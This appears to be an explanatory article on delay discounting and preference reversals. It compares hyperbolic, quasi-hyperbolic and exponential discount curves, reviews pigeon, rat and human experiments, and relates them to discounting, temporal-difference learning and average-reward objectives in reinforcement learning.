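# Do agents trained by reinforcement learning acquire hyperbolic discounting and preference reversals?

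## Delay discounting, preference reversals and how reinforcement learning values the future

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's value as the wait for it grows. Psychologists and economists measure it by offering a choice between a small reward soon (the smaller-sooner option) and a larger one later (the larger-later option). Many people choose the smaller-sooner reward when it is available soon, but switch to the larger-later one when the experimenter adds the same delay to both. This switch is a preference reversal, and psychologists found it in pigeons and rats before they found it in people.

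Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most of its methods give a delayed reward less weight than an immediate one, as animals do. This raises the question of whether training also produces the preference reversals seen in animals. The answer depends on some definitions that are easy to confuse.

### Three discount functions

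A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward that arrives after a delay t, relative to the same reward now. A reward of size A after a delay t is then worth A × d(t) at the moment of choice. The function can describe an animal or a program equally well, which is why *Don't Let Me Do That!*, an article on how decision-makers bind themselves in advance, uses the word "agent" for both. We can estimate d(t) by asking a series of questions, such as whether a person would rather have $30 today or $100 in a year, without knowing how the agent works internally.

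Exponential discounting has the formula

d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1.

Value shrinks by the same fraction at every step. With γ = 0.9 a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value for each further step of delay, whether that step is the next one or the hundredth. (Psychologists tend to write the same curve as e^(−kt), which is γ^t with γ = e^(−k).)

Hyperbolic discounting has the formula

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0.

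This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves the value of a reward, while the step from nine to ten reduces the remaining value by only about 9 per cent.

Economists often prefer a third form, quasi-hyperbolic or "beta-delta" discounting, because it is easier to calculate with:

d(0) = 1, and d(t) = β × δ^t for every t of 1 or more.

Here δ plays the same role as γ, and β, when it is below 1, further reduces the value of everything that is not immediate, but only once, however long the delay. In the lecture *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson (2010) gives illustrative discount rates of about 0.5 for a step of delay that starts now and 0.05 for a step that starts later. He opens by asking the audience to choose between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then to choose again with both delayed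 by a further week. Someone who chooses the shorter massage today but the longer one for next week has reversed their preference.

### One unit against two

Suppose an agent can choose between 1 unit of reward after t steps and 2 units after t + 3 steps. Changing t changes the delay to both rewards but not the three-step gap between them. The table gives the value of each option at t = 0, when the smaller reward is immediate, and at t = 5.

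| Discount function | Values at t = 0 (1 unit, 2 units) | Values at t = 5 (1 unit, 2 units) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.167 and 0.222 | smaller, then larger |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1 and 0.729 | 0.295 and 0.430 | smaller, then larger |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 and 1.458 | 0.590 and 0.861 | larger both times |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | 1 and 0.686 | 0.168 and 0.115 | smaller both times |

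The hyperbolic agent's preference reverses at t = 2, where each option is worth a third of a unit. It takes the single unit when the smaller reward is closer than that, and prefers to wait for two units when it is further away. The quasi-hyperbolic agent switches to waiting as soon as the smaller reward is no longer immediate. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a paper on models of everyday choices over time, plots the two curves side by side and derives the same behavioural prediction from both.

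Neither exponential agent reverses its preference at any t, because adding the same delay to both options shrinks their values in the same proportion. For this pair of options, an exponential agent always waits if γ is above about 0.79 and never waits if γ is lower.

### Impatience and inconsistency

The agent with γ = 0.7 is very impatient and turns down twice the reward to avoid a three-step wait, but its preferences are consistent. Five steps ahead it plans to take the single unit, and it does so when the time comes. The hyperbolic agent, five steps ahead, plans to wait for the 2 units, but a few steps later it drops that plan and takes 1. It is time-inconsistent because it ranks the same plans differently at different times without having learned anything new.

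Two agents can be similarly impatient but differ in consistency, because impatience depends on how much weight a delayed reward gets, while inconsistency depends on the shape of the discount curve. The two agents here give almost identical weight to a reward five steps away (0.168 and 0.167) and make the same choice at t = 0, so an observer who saw only that choice could not tell them apart.

Conversely, a relatively patient agent can be inconsistent. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 values a reward ten steps away at half its immediate value, whereas the agent with γ = 0.7 values it at less than 3 per cent. But if the hyperbolic agent must choose between 1 unit and 1.2 units three steps later, it takes the 1 when that is immediate (1 against 0.92) and the 1.2 when both are ten steps further off (0.50 against 0.52).

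Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* models household saving by consumers with hyperbolic discount functions. These consumers have a reason to restrict their own future choices, for instance by putting money into an asset that they cannot sell immediately. Consumers who are impatient but consistent over time have no such reason, because they will still prefer their original plan later.

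### The front-end delay test

The front-end delay test distinguishes inconsistency from impatience by adding the same delay before both options and checking whether the choice changes. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, but if the offer were $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. According to *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, the general finding is that a common delay tends to make people more patient.

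The test can miss a hyperbolic agent. In the 1-against-2 example, adding one step of delay doesn't change the agent's choice, because the two values cross at a delay of two steps. With k = 0.1, the same pair never produces a reversal, because the agent already prefers the 2 units at t = 0 and added delay only strengthens that preference. A fair test needs a pair in which the agent prefers the smaller reward, ideally by a small margin, when it is immediate, and a common delay long enough to pass the crossing point.

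The reversal test can also give a positive result for an agent that doesn't discount hyperbolically. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out that exponential curves produce a reversal if the smaller reward loses value at a faster rate than the larger one. If γ is 0.7 for the single unit and 0.75 for the 2 units, the single unit is worth more at t = 0 (1 against 0.84), but the 2 units are worth more at t = 5 (0.20 against 0.17). So a reversal only rules out a single exponential curve applied to both rewards.

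There is a further complication, which concerns when the experimenter asks. The cheap way to run the test is to put both questions in one sitting: now or later, and then far off or slightly further off. But inconsistency is about what happens as time passes, and a person who gives different answers to two questions on the same afternoon has not yet gone back on anything. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that the one-sitting test mixes together:

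- Stationarity: at any one date, the ranking of two rewards depends on their sizes and the gap between them, and not on how far off the pair is.
- Time invariance: what counts is the distance from the moment of choice, and not the date on the calendar.
- Time consistency: the ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as the date of evaluation moves.

Any two of these properties imply the third. A preference reversal in a single sitting violates stationarity, but it shows time inconsistency only if the person's preferences are also time invariant, which they may not be. Someone who is short of cash this week but will have plenty next month can violate stationarity and still be time consistent. In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's example about drinking wine on particular days, stationarity fails even though the drinker has the same preference today and on day 10 about whether to drink wine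 on day 10.

Halevy checked how much this matters by asking students at the University of British Columbia twice. In week 0 they chose between $100 and some amount from $99 to $110 a week later, once with the $100 immediate and once with it four weeks away. (Parallel lists used $10.) In week 4, when the distant $100 had become immediate, they chose again. More than half of the 117 students in the main analysis were time consistent, but a quarter of those gave non-stationary answers, so a one-sitting test would have wrongly classed them as inconsistent. The same test would have missed about half of the inconsistent students, because their preferences were stationary.

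Some studies do follow the same people over time. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a review, describes an experiment by Read and Van Leeuwen in which people chose a snack for the following week, then chose again a week later with the snacks in front of them. They chose the healthy snack more often in advance. The review describes this as consistent with hyperbolic discounting of future health, but it also lists later studies that challenge the hyperbolic account of reversals.

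The problem is easier in one respect for an artificial agent. Once training has stopped, the agent's parameters are fixed. If nothing in its input indicates the date either, it treats the same situation the same way whenever it meets it, which is time invariance. A reversal in one sitting then does imply that the agent would abandon its earlier ranking as the rewards drew near. An agent that is still learning between the two choices might instead switch because of what it has learned.

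### How reinforcement learning values the future

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes its situation, called the state, and picks an action, which brings it a numerical reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes the policy to bring in more reward over time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of choosing between immediate and later reward with a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd earns the drone a high reward at once, but its battery is low, and leaving to recharge may earn more in the long run.

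To compare such courses of action the agent needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. That number is the return:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor. This is exponential discounting, with d(t) = γ^t, and it is standard practice to make it part of the task's definition. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal quickly. For example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, the agent maximises only the next reward. When a task has a known length, designers can set γ to 1, which removes discounting.

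Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 behaves as if the interaction will last about 20 steps on average. In practice, engineers often choose γ for other reasons. Fedus and colleagues note that its size affects how stable the learning is, and that researchers have come to treat it as one more setting to tune. A psychologist infers a pigeon's k from its choices, whereas the designer of a learning program sets γ directly and still has to test whether the program's choices match it.

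The agent cannot see its future return, so many methods have it learn a value function V, an estimate of the return to expect from each situation. The return has a convenient property, G_t = r_t + γ G_(t+1): the return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next situation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this to correct its estimates after every step, without waiting for the final outcome:

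V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η [r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)]

The term in square brackets is the TD error, the difference between a slightly better-informed estimate and the old one. The learning rate η sets what fraction of that difference each update removes. The better-informed estimate itself includes an estimate, V(s_(t+1)), and updating one estimate using another is called bootstrapping.

In the larger-later example, an agent passes through four situations and receives 2 units in the last one, three steps after the start. Suppose γ = 0.9, η = 0.5 and every estimate begins at zero. On the first run, only the last situation's estimate changes, rising to 1. On the second run, the estimate for the situation before it rises to 0.45. The starting situation's estimate stays at zero until the fourth run, when it reaches about 0.09. With enough repetition, it settles at 2 × 0.9³ = 1.458, the figure in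 the table. The formula therefore gives the value that learning eventually reaches, but the agent may have to act for a long time before its estimate gets there.

Other methods adjust the policy directly, without relying on a table of values. All of these methods face the credit-assignment problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who observed that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Delay makes the problem harder because the agent does many other things before the reward arrives, most of them irrelevant, and the reward carries little information about which of them caused it. In a toy case from the survey, the agent makes several choices on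 the way to a goal, but the first one alone decides whether it gets there. An agent that sees only the final reward has to discover this from repeated experience. One common aid is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recent situations and actions that lets a late reward update them directly.

### Four routes to the animal pattern

Reinforcement learning could give an agent an animal-like preference reversal through its objective. The designer chooses the discount function, which does not have to be γ^t. An agent trained to maximise hyperbolically discounted reward might simply learn the behaviour that this objective rewards. Assessing this possibility requires checking which objectives are in use and which choices score highest under them.

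The learning process is another possible source of preference reversals. An agent trained on an exactly exponential objective may still not acquire the preferences that objective implies, because its estimates have not converged or because its method of assigning credit treats long delays differently from short ones. It is not obvious from the update rule alone whether such errors would only make the agent more impatient or would change the shape of its discount curve enough to produce a reversal.

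Some agents learn over several time horizons at once by keeping a set of value functions, each with its own γ, and combining them to choose actions. Although each value function discounts exponentially, the combination may not. Fedus and colleagues built such an agent to approximate the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + kt), and neuroscientists have proposed similar mixtures as models of animal choice.

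Finally, language models learn to predict human text before any reinforcement learning takes place. That text includes accounts of people spending their savings, putting off work and choosing the dessert, as well as textbooks on hyperbolic discounting that contain the standard questions and typical answers. A language model that reversed its preferences might have learned the pattern from this text rather than from reinforcement learning, though later training could strengthen or weaken it.

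## Experiments in which animals reverse their preferences

A hungry pigeon will peck a lit disc, called a key, thousands of times for a few seconds of access to grain. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) had pigeons peck keys to choose between 2 seconds of grain immediately and 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second wait. The pigeons invariably preferred the immediate 2 seconds.

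On its own, the pigeons' choice of the small reward shows only impatience, since an exponential discounter with γ below 0.84 per second would choose the same way. Rachlin and Green therefore added an earlier choice between two keys. Pecking either key led to a wait of T seconds, after which one key gave the pigeons the original choice and the other gave them only the large reward. When T was short, the pigeons pecked the key that led to both options and then took the small reward, but when T was long, they pecked the key that led only to the large one.

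A single exponential curve cannot explain this behavior, because an agent whose ranking never changes has no use for a key that takes away its preferred reward. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per second prefers the small reward when it is less than 3 seconds away and the large one when the small one is further away. The pigeon only needs to have learned that one key leads to 2 seconds of grain and the other to 4 seconds of grain a little later, without foreseeing that it would otherwise choose the small reward.

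In 1974 the psychiatrist George Ainslie tried a different arrangement with ten pigeons. Pecking a key brought a small amount of food at once, and leaving it alone brought a larger amount later. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it kept the first key from becoming available. Three of the birds learned to peck the early key consistently, which forced them to wait for the larger reward. They left it alone when it had no effect on what came later, so they were not just pecking any lit key. The other seven never learned to commit themselves this way, so the experiment shows that pigeons can do it but not that they usually do.

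In both experiments the commitment was binding, whereas in *Commitment using punishment* (1996) pigeons could commit only by choosing to be punished if they later took the smaller-sooner reward. They did commit, but the smaller reward was still available, and they occasionally took it despite the punishment.

### Six pigeons and a growing delay

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, left out the commitment key and varied only the delay. They kept six pigeons at 80 per cent of their normal weight and gave each one 40 to 45 trials a day. Each trial began with a green key on the left and a white key on the right. A peck on green turned both keys dark and, D seconds later, raised the hopper for 2 seconds. A peck on white also turned both keys dark, but raised the hopper after D + 4 seconds and for 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the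 bird did, so choosing the earlier reward didn't bring the next trial any sooner.

This is a front-end delay test in which D is the delay common to both options. D began at 0.01 seconds for all six birds, which made the small reward practically immediate. For birds 1, 2 and 3, it then rose through 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds before returning to 0.01. For birds 4, 5 and 6, it went straight from 0.01 to 12 seconds and then came down through the same values. Ainslie and Herrnstein changed D only after the birds' choices had settled. The experiment took 320 sessions over 11 months, or about 46 sessions and 1,800 choices per bird for each condition.

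All six birds preferred the small reward at the start, and all six switched to the large one on most or all trials as D grew. The switch came when D was between 0.01 and 8 seconds, whether D had risen in steps or jumped.

The simple hyperbola also predicts a switch, though within narrower limits. If 4 seconds of grain is worth twice as much as 2, the two values cross at

D = 4 − 1/k seconds.

A bird that prefers the small reward at D = 0 must therefore have a k above 0.25 per second, so grain loses half its value to the bird in less than 4 seconds. However steeply the bird discounts, its preference reverses before D reaches 4 seconds. A pigeon that still took the small reward at D = 6 wouldn't fit this curve, unless the second 2 seconds of grain were worth less to it than the first. If 4 seconds of grain is worth only one and a half times as much as 2, the limit rises from 4 seconds to 8.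 The experiment is therefore strong evidence of a reversal but weaker evidence for this exact curve.

The last condition, in which D returned to 0.01 seconds, provides a check on whether birds 1, 2 and 3 had simply become more patient over the months. Four birds went back to the small reward on virtually all trials, so the delay was controlling their choices. Birds 2 and 5 kept choosing the large reward on every trial.

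No fixed discount function d(t), whatever its shape, can explain the choices of birds 2 and 5. The amounts and delays were the same in the first and last conditions, so d(t) would rank the rewards the same way both times, but these birds chose differently, so something about the birds themselves had changed. The order of the delays can't be the whole explanation either. Bird 2's delay dropped from 12 seconds to 0.01 seconds in one step, while bird 5's came down gradually, and the other birds on each schedule went back to the small reward.

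One possibility is that experience of waiting made the birds more willing to wait. *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts* (Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie, 2024) lists earlier studies in which longer exposure to delays, or a gradual increase in them, raised the share of larger-later choices. Another possibility is that the birds did not discover that pecking green now brought food immediately. By then they were pecking white almost every time, and Ainslie and Herrnstein's procedure never made them peck green. Two birds are too few to decide between these explanations, but either way the choice at a given delay depended on earlier training. An experimenter who tests a learning agent at one delay and then at another therefore needs to retest it at the first before attributing the difference to the delay.

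Whether a pigeon becomes more patient when both rewards are further away depends on the signals it gets during the wait, as well as on the rewards and delays. Calvert, Green and Myerson (2011), in *Discounting in Pigeons When the Choice is between Two Delayed Rewards*, added a common delay of 3, 5 or 10 seconds to both options and found that pigeons discounted the later reward more steeply, the opposite of the usual effect. In that experiment, one stimulus marked the time to the small reward and another marked the time to the large one. When they instead gave the common delay its own signal, separate from the signal for the extra wait, discounting became shallower as the common delay grew, as it does in people.

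### What the slope of an indifference line reveals

Testing one pair of rewards at several delays shows whether an animal reverses its preference for that pair. The psychologist James Mazur devised a more general procedure, which measures how much longer an animal will wait for a larger reward and how that extra wait changes as the rewards get further away in time.

The animal chooses between a standard option, whose delay stays fixed, and an adjusting option with a different amount of food. Suppose the adjusting option is larger. The apparatus lengthens that option's delay when the animal keeps choosing it and shortens the delay when the animal keeps choosing the standard option. The delay eventually settles at an indifference point, where the animal picks each option about half the time. The experimenter repeats the procedure with other standard delays and plots the adjusting delay against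 the standard one.

Let the small reward be A_S after a delay D_S, and the large reward A_L after a delay D_L. At an indifference point the two values are equal. For a hyperbolic discounter this means A_S/(1 + kD_S) = A_L/(1 + kD_L), which rearranges to

D_L = r × D_S + (r − 1)/k, where r = A_L/A_S.

This is a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two amounts. For an exponential discounter the equation is A_S × γ^(D_S) = A_L × γ^(D_L), which gives

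D_L = D_S + ln(r)/(−ln γ).

Here the slope is 1 whatever the amounts are. The table shows the longest wait that each kind of animal would accept for a reward twice as large, with k = 0.5 and γ = 0.71 per second. With these values, both animals would accept the same longest wait when the small reward is immediate.

| Wait for the small reward | Longest wait for the double reward, hyperbolic | Longest wait for the double reward, exponential |
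|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 12 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 22 seconds | 12 seconds |

The exponential animal will wait at most 2 extra seconds for the larger reward, however far away the small reward is. The hyperbolic animal will wait up to 2 extra seconds when the small reward is immediate, 7 when it is 5 seconds away and 12 when it is 10 seconds away. If the larger reward is double the small one and takes 4 extra seconds, as in the pigeon experiments, the hyperbolic animal refuses it in the first case and accepts it in the other two. A slope above 1 therefore implies preference reversals for every extra delay that the animal rejects when the small reward is near and accepts when it is further away.

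Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, ran the procedure with one food portion against two, one against three, and two against three. The hyperbola predicts slopes of 2, 3 and 1.5. In both species the slope depended on the ratio of the amounts, which cannot happen under a single exponential curve. It could happen under exponential discounting if the animals discounted small amounts faster than large ones, because the slope would then equal the ratio of the two discount rates. But to match the hyperbola's slopes, they would have to discount two portions exactly half as fast as one, and three portions a third as fast, which would be quite a coincidence.

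The procedure requires only choices, so it also works on a computer program. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* adapts it for a simulated agent with two actions, varying one delay until the agent takes each action equally often over 300 trials.

People don't always produce the steep line. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* (Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues, 2006), 20 people chose between 5 yen soon and 20 yen later, and waited through the delay each time. They judged the delays from the number of black patches in two mosaics, which filled with colour as they pressed a button. Hyperbolic discounting predicts a slope of 4 here, but the average slope was 1.1. Under a more flexible model, which includes the exponential as a special case, 14 of the 20 were purely exponential and only two were close to hyperbolic.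 The session had a time limit, and Schweighofer and colleagues calculated that exponential discounting earned the most money under it. Each participant had at least one full training session first, so they may have learned a rule that suited the game.

### Seconds for pigeons, months for people

Mazur's line meets the vertical axis at (r − 1)/k, which gives the steepness of discounting, k. From this, Mazur and Biondi estimated that delay reduces the value of food four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons. In *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*, Mazur adjusted the amount of food instead of the delay. Pigeons chose between an adjustable amount of food after half a second and 3 seconds of access to food after a longer delay. Delay affected their choices much as it had under the adjusting-delay procedure.

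The rats in *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails to Encode Deliberative Strategies* had a fitted k of about 0.08 per second, so food lost half its value in about 12 seconds. A rate four or five times as high would be 0.32 to 0.4 per second, which would halve the value of a pigeon's grain in about 3 seconds. That agrees reasonably well with Ainslie and Herrnstein's birds, whose first choices require a k of more than 0.25. Gomes-Ng and colleagues also note that pigeons choose more impulsively than rats, monkeys or people in such tasks, and that species with a higher metabolic rate tend to be more impulsive.

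Pigeons discount more than a million times as steeply as people, judging by a typical question for human participants. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) gives the example of choosing between $10 in 1 day and $15 in 25 days. Someone who finds the two equally attractive has a k of about 0.02 per day, which means that money loses half its value for them when it is delayed by about 47 days.

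Few people would take that number as a fact about pigeons and people, because the two tasks have so little in common. Wang and Monterosso describe how a rat learns what the options are. On many trials only one lever is available, so the rat has to press it and experience the outcome, such as one pellet immediately or two pellets after 3 seconds. The trials with both levers can measure preference only after the rat has learned this. People mostly read the amounts and delays. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, a review, stresses that the rewards in human tasks are also usually hypothetical, so the participant never experiences the delay.

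When people experience the delays, they can discount rewards about as steeply as pigeons do. The participants in Schweighofer and colleagues' game had a γ of about 0.77 per second, which halves the value of a reward in under 3 seconds. The same people would presumably not halve the value of $15 over a 3-second delay in a questionnaire.

This difference makes an animal's choice harder to interpret. A person who turns down $15 in 25 days knows the amount and the delay, but a pigeon that turns down the white key may either dislike the wait or have learned poorly what the key brings, perhaps because a long gap between peck and grain makes the connection harder to learn. *Time discounting and time preference in animals* (2016) raises this possibility and suggests that standard tasks may greatly overestimate how much animals discount, and even that the similar shape of human and animal curves may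 be a coincidence. Vanderveldt, Oliveira and Green give more weight to the similarity in their review, *Delay discounting*, which finds that a hyperboloid (a hyperbola with an extra parameter for its curvature) describes discounting well across species and situations.

Like the pigeon, a typical reinforcement learning agent isn't told the delay and has to learn what each action leads to by trying it. A language model that reads a question about dollars and days is more like the human participant, because the question states the delay.

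### Why a good fit does not establish a reversal

Hyperbolas usually fit questionnaire answers well, often with an R² (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) above 0.9. A hyperbola implies preference reversals, but a good fit may not mean that the person will reverse their preferences. Researchers can test this by checking whether a person's fitted k predicts which pairs of rewards they reverse on.

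*In search of the preference reversal zone* (Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill, 2022) reviews several of the first results, which were mixed. In a 2019 experiment by Pope and colleagues, smokers had higher values of k and needed a longer common delay before they switched to the larger reward, which is roughly what the hyperbola predicts for a group. Kable and Glimcher (2010) compared choices with and without a 60-day delay added to both options. For many of the choices, the hyperbola didn't predict a switch. Where it did, most participants didn't change their answer, and those who did were as likely to move towards the smaller-sooner reward as away from it.

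People usually discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, so these tests may predict the reversal at the wrong delay if they use one k for both rewards. Glautier and colleagues therefore estimated a separate rate for each of two hypothetical amounts, £820 and £1,000. Each participant answered 160 questions of the form "would you like this much now, or £1,000 in six months?", with delays from a week to two years. A computer immediately fitted the participant's curves and used them to generate further questions in pairs. One question in each pair offered £820 after a delay or £1,000 after a longer one, and the other brought both rewards forward by the same length of time, so that the £820 was immediate.

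For some pairs, the fitted curves predicted that the person would choose the £1,000 both times, and for others the £820 both times. The remaining pairs fell in the "preference reversal zone" of the paper's title, where the curves predicted a choice of £1,000 when both payments were far off and £820 when they were near. Glautier and colleagues built one set of pairs from the hyperbolic fits and another from exponential fits, which can also produce reversals when the two amounts are discounted at different rates.

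Of the 282 people who finished the first stage, 89 were excluded because their answers were too irregular to use. Another 84 were excluded because they did not discount the £820 more steeply, which the exponential prediction required, and two more because of technical errors. The remaining 107 mostly behaved as predicted on the pairs where no reversal was expected. On the pairs where a reversal was expected, the vast majority of choices were for the £820 at both distances, and very few people reversed. The hyperbolic model predicted reversals no better than the exponential one.

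This doesn't mean that the participants never reverse. They switched from always waiting to never waiting somewhere between the shortest pairs and the ones in the supposed zone, and Glautier and colleagues think that reversals may lie in that stretch. The average delay was 4.3 months in the questions used for fitting and 54.4 months in the questions used for testing. People turned out to be more impatient over years than curves fitted to shorter delays implied. (And since everyone answered in one sitting, even a reversal would only have shown non-stationary preferences in Halevy's sense.)

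The data gave little support to the idea that one curve is right. The hyperbola fitted to first-stage answers predicted second-stage answers better than the exponential did for 75 of the 107 people. When Glautier and colleagues fitted the curves to both stages together, an exponential with a single rate fit best overall by a wide margin. But for individual people, the single-rate hyperbola fit best for 42 and the single-rate exponential for 36.

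A discount curve can fit the data well and still be wrong about reversals. A hyperbola with k = 0.25 and an exponential with γ = 0.83 differ by no more than about 0.03 at delays of zero to four steps, which is less than the noise in most people's answers. Both agents would take 1 unit now over 1.6 units three steps later, valuing the later reward at 0.91. When both delays are 12 steps longer, the hyperbolic agent switches to the larger reward (0.25 against 0.34), while the exponential agent still takes the single unit (0.107 against 0.098). Someone who had measured only the first four steps could report an excellent fit for either curve but could not tell whether the agent would switch.

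The usual questionnaire also can't measure the slope of the indifference plot if the smaller reward is always immediate, because every answer then falls on the vertical axis, where D_S = 0. The experimenter learns how much extra waiting a person accepts when the small reward is available now, but has to assume the slope. Mazur delayed both rewards and measured it. For an artificial agent, too, it is safer to offer a pair of rewards at several delays and record its choices, since a curve fitted to choices against an immediate reward still relies on an assumed slope.

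## Whether animals discount delay or maximise reward rate

A pigeon in Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment chose between the same two rewards dozens of times a day, so its food for the day depended on a long run of choices. Ecologists start from that fact in the foraging theory that grew out of a 1966 paper by MacArthur and Pianka, which holds that an animal does best by maximising its energy intake per unit of time. Waiting is a disadvantage only because the animal could have spent the time getting other food. This theory has no discount function, but an animal that followed it could look just like a hyperbolic discounter.

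Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, go through the algebra. Suppose that every trial offers the same two options, and that after each reward the animal waits c seconds for the next trial. If it always takes a reward of size r that arrives after t seconds, each trial lasts t + c seconds and its reward rate is

r/(t + c) = (r/c) × 1/(1 + t/c).

The last part is a hyperbola with k = 1/c. Since c is the same for both options, ranking them by reward rate or by hyperbolic value gives the same order. A gap of 1 second between trials makes the animal appear to have a k of 1 per second, and a gap of 10 seconds makes it appear a tenth as impatient.

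The pigeons chose between 2 seconds of food after D seconds and 4 seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. The two options give equal rates when 2/(D + c) = 4/(D + 4 + c), which means D + c = 4. The table gives the rates in seconds of food per second, excluding eating time, for a fixed gap of 1 second and for trials that last 60 seconds whatever the bird does.

| D | Small and large, 1-second gap | Small and large, 60-second trials |
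|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.00 and 0.80 | 0.033 and 0.067 |
| 3 seconds | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.033 and 0.067 |
| 6 seconds | 0.29 and 0.36 | 0.033 and 0.067 |

With the 1-second gap, the choice that maximises reward rate switches from small to large at D = 3, as does the choice of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1. Mazur's indifference line doesn't distinguish rate maximisation from hyperbolic discounting either. Setting the two reward rates equal gives D_L = r × D_S + (r − 1)c, where r is now the ratio of the larger amount to the smaller. This is the hyperbolic line with c in place of 1/k.

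### Why a rate maximiser can switch and still be consistent

The rate maximiser in the table changes its choice when D changes, but it never reverses a plan. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, by Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, derives the rule a rate maximiser should follow, which is to take the larger reward if the extra reward per extra second of waiting is higher than the best overall rate it can achieve. Here the larger reward brings 2 extra units for 4 extra seconds, or 0.5 per second, whatever the value of D. When D is 0, the rate maximiser can earn 2 per second by taking the small reward every time, so it should not wait. When D is 6, the best it can earn is 0.36 per second, so it should wait for the larger reward.

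After those 6 seconds pass, the small reward is immediate and the large one is 4 seconds away. If the experimenter lets the animal choose again, it could take the small reward and start the next trial 4 seconds sooner. But those 4 seconds are worth only 4 × 0.36 ≈ 1.45 units, less than the 2 extra units it gets by waiting, so it sticks to its plan and waits. Its choice switches between D = 0 and D = 6 because time has a different value in the two environments.

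A different agent might recalculate r/(t + c) at each choice, measuring t from that moment. This agent is effectively a hyperbolic discounter, and with c = 1 it abandons its plan to wait once the small reward is immediate.

An experiment that varies only D between blocks of sessions cannot distinguish these two agents. Rachlin and Green's commitment key can at least partly distinguish them, because their pigeons pecked it when the rewards were far enough away, and a consistent rate maximiser would have no reason to do so.

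### The same objective in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning tasks are continuing, meaning that they have no natural end. For these, a designer can drop the discount factor and have the agent maximise its average reward per step, usually written ρ. Schwartz proposed the first learning algorithm for this objective in 1993, according to *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019). In the usual TD version, the agent subtracts its estimate of ρ from every reward, so that the TD error becomes

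r_t − ρ + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

Each step of waiting therefore subtracts ρ from a reward's value, however far in the future the step is. A reward r that takes t steps is worth r − ρt. Sutlief and colleagues give the same formula for how much an option is worth to an animal that maximises its reward rate.

That formula looks linear in t, but ρ itself depends on what the agent does. Sutlief and colleagues separate it into the part that comes from the option and the part that comes from everything else. If the agent spends t_out seconds elsewhere in each cycle, earning reward there at a rate ρ_out, the option's value as a fraction of its reward is

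(1 − ρ_out × t/r)/(1 + t/t_out).

The denominator produces the same hyperbola as before. The numerator subtracts the reward that the agent could have earned elsewhere during the delay, which grows in proportion to the delay. In one of their examples, a reward of 4 units takes 4 seconds, and the rest of the cycle brings 0.7 units in 3 seconds. The reward is worth 1.31 units now, or 33 per cent of its size. A reward of 8 units with the same delay would be worth 38 per cent of its size, because the reward forgone elsewhere is a smaller fraction of it. So an agent that does not discount delay also appears to discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, as people do.

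This explanation doesn't easily apply to people answering questionnaires. Someone who waits 25 days for $15 can eat and earn other money in the meantime, so the wait doesn't use up their time. A reviewer of Sutlief and colleagues' paper raised this point, and added that many animal studies already try to separate time preference from reward rate.

Most deep reinforcement learning agents still discount, even in continuing tasks, and whether they also maximise average reward depends on γ. For example, an agent might add up the discounted rewards of all future trials for the pair with D = 6 and a 1-second gap. With γ = 0.8 per second, always taking the small reward is worth 0.66 and always taking the large one 0.47, so the agent takes the small reward and earns less per second. With γ = 0.95, the values are 4.87 and 5.55, so it waits for the large reward. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is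 Not an Optimization Problem* points out more generally that common algorithms such as Q-learning find different policies for different values of γ and do not optimise the average reward.

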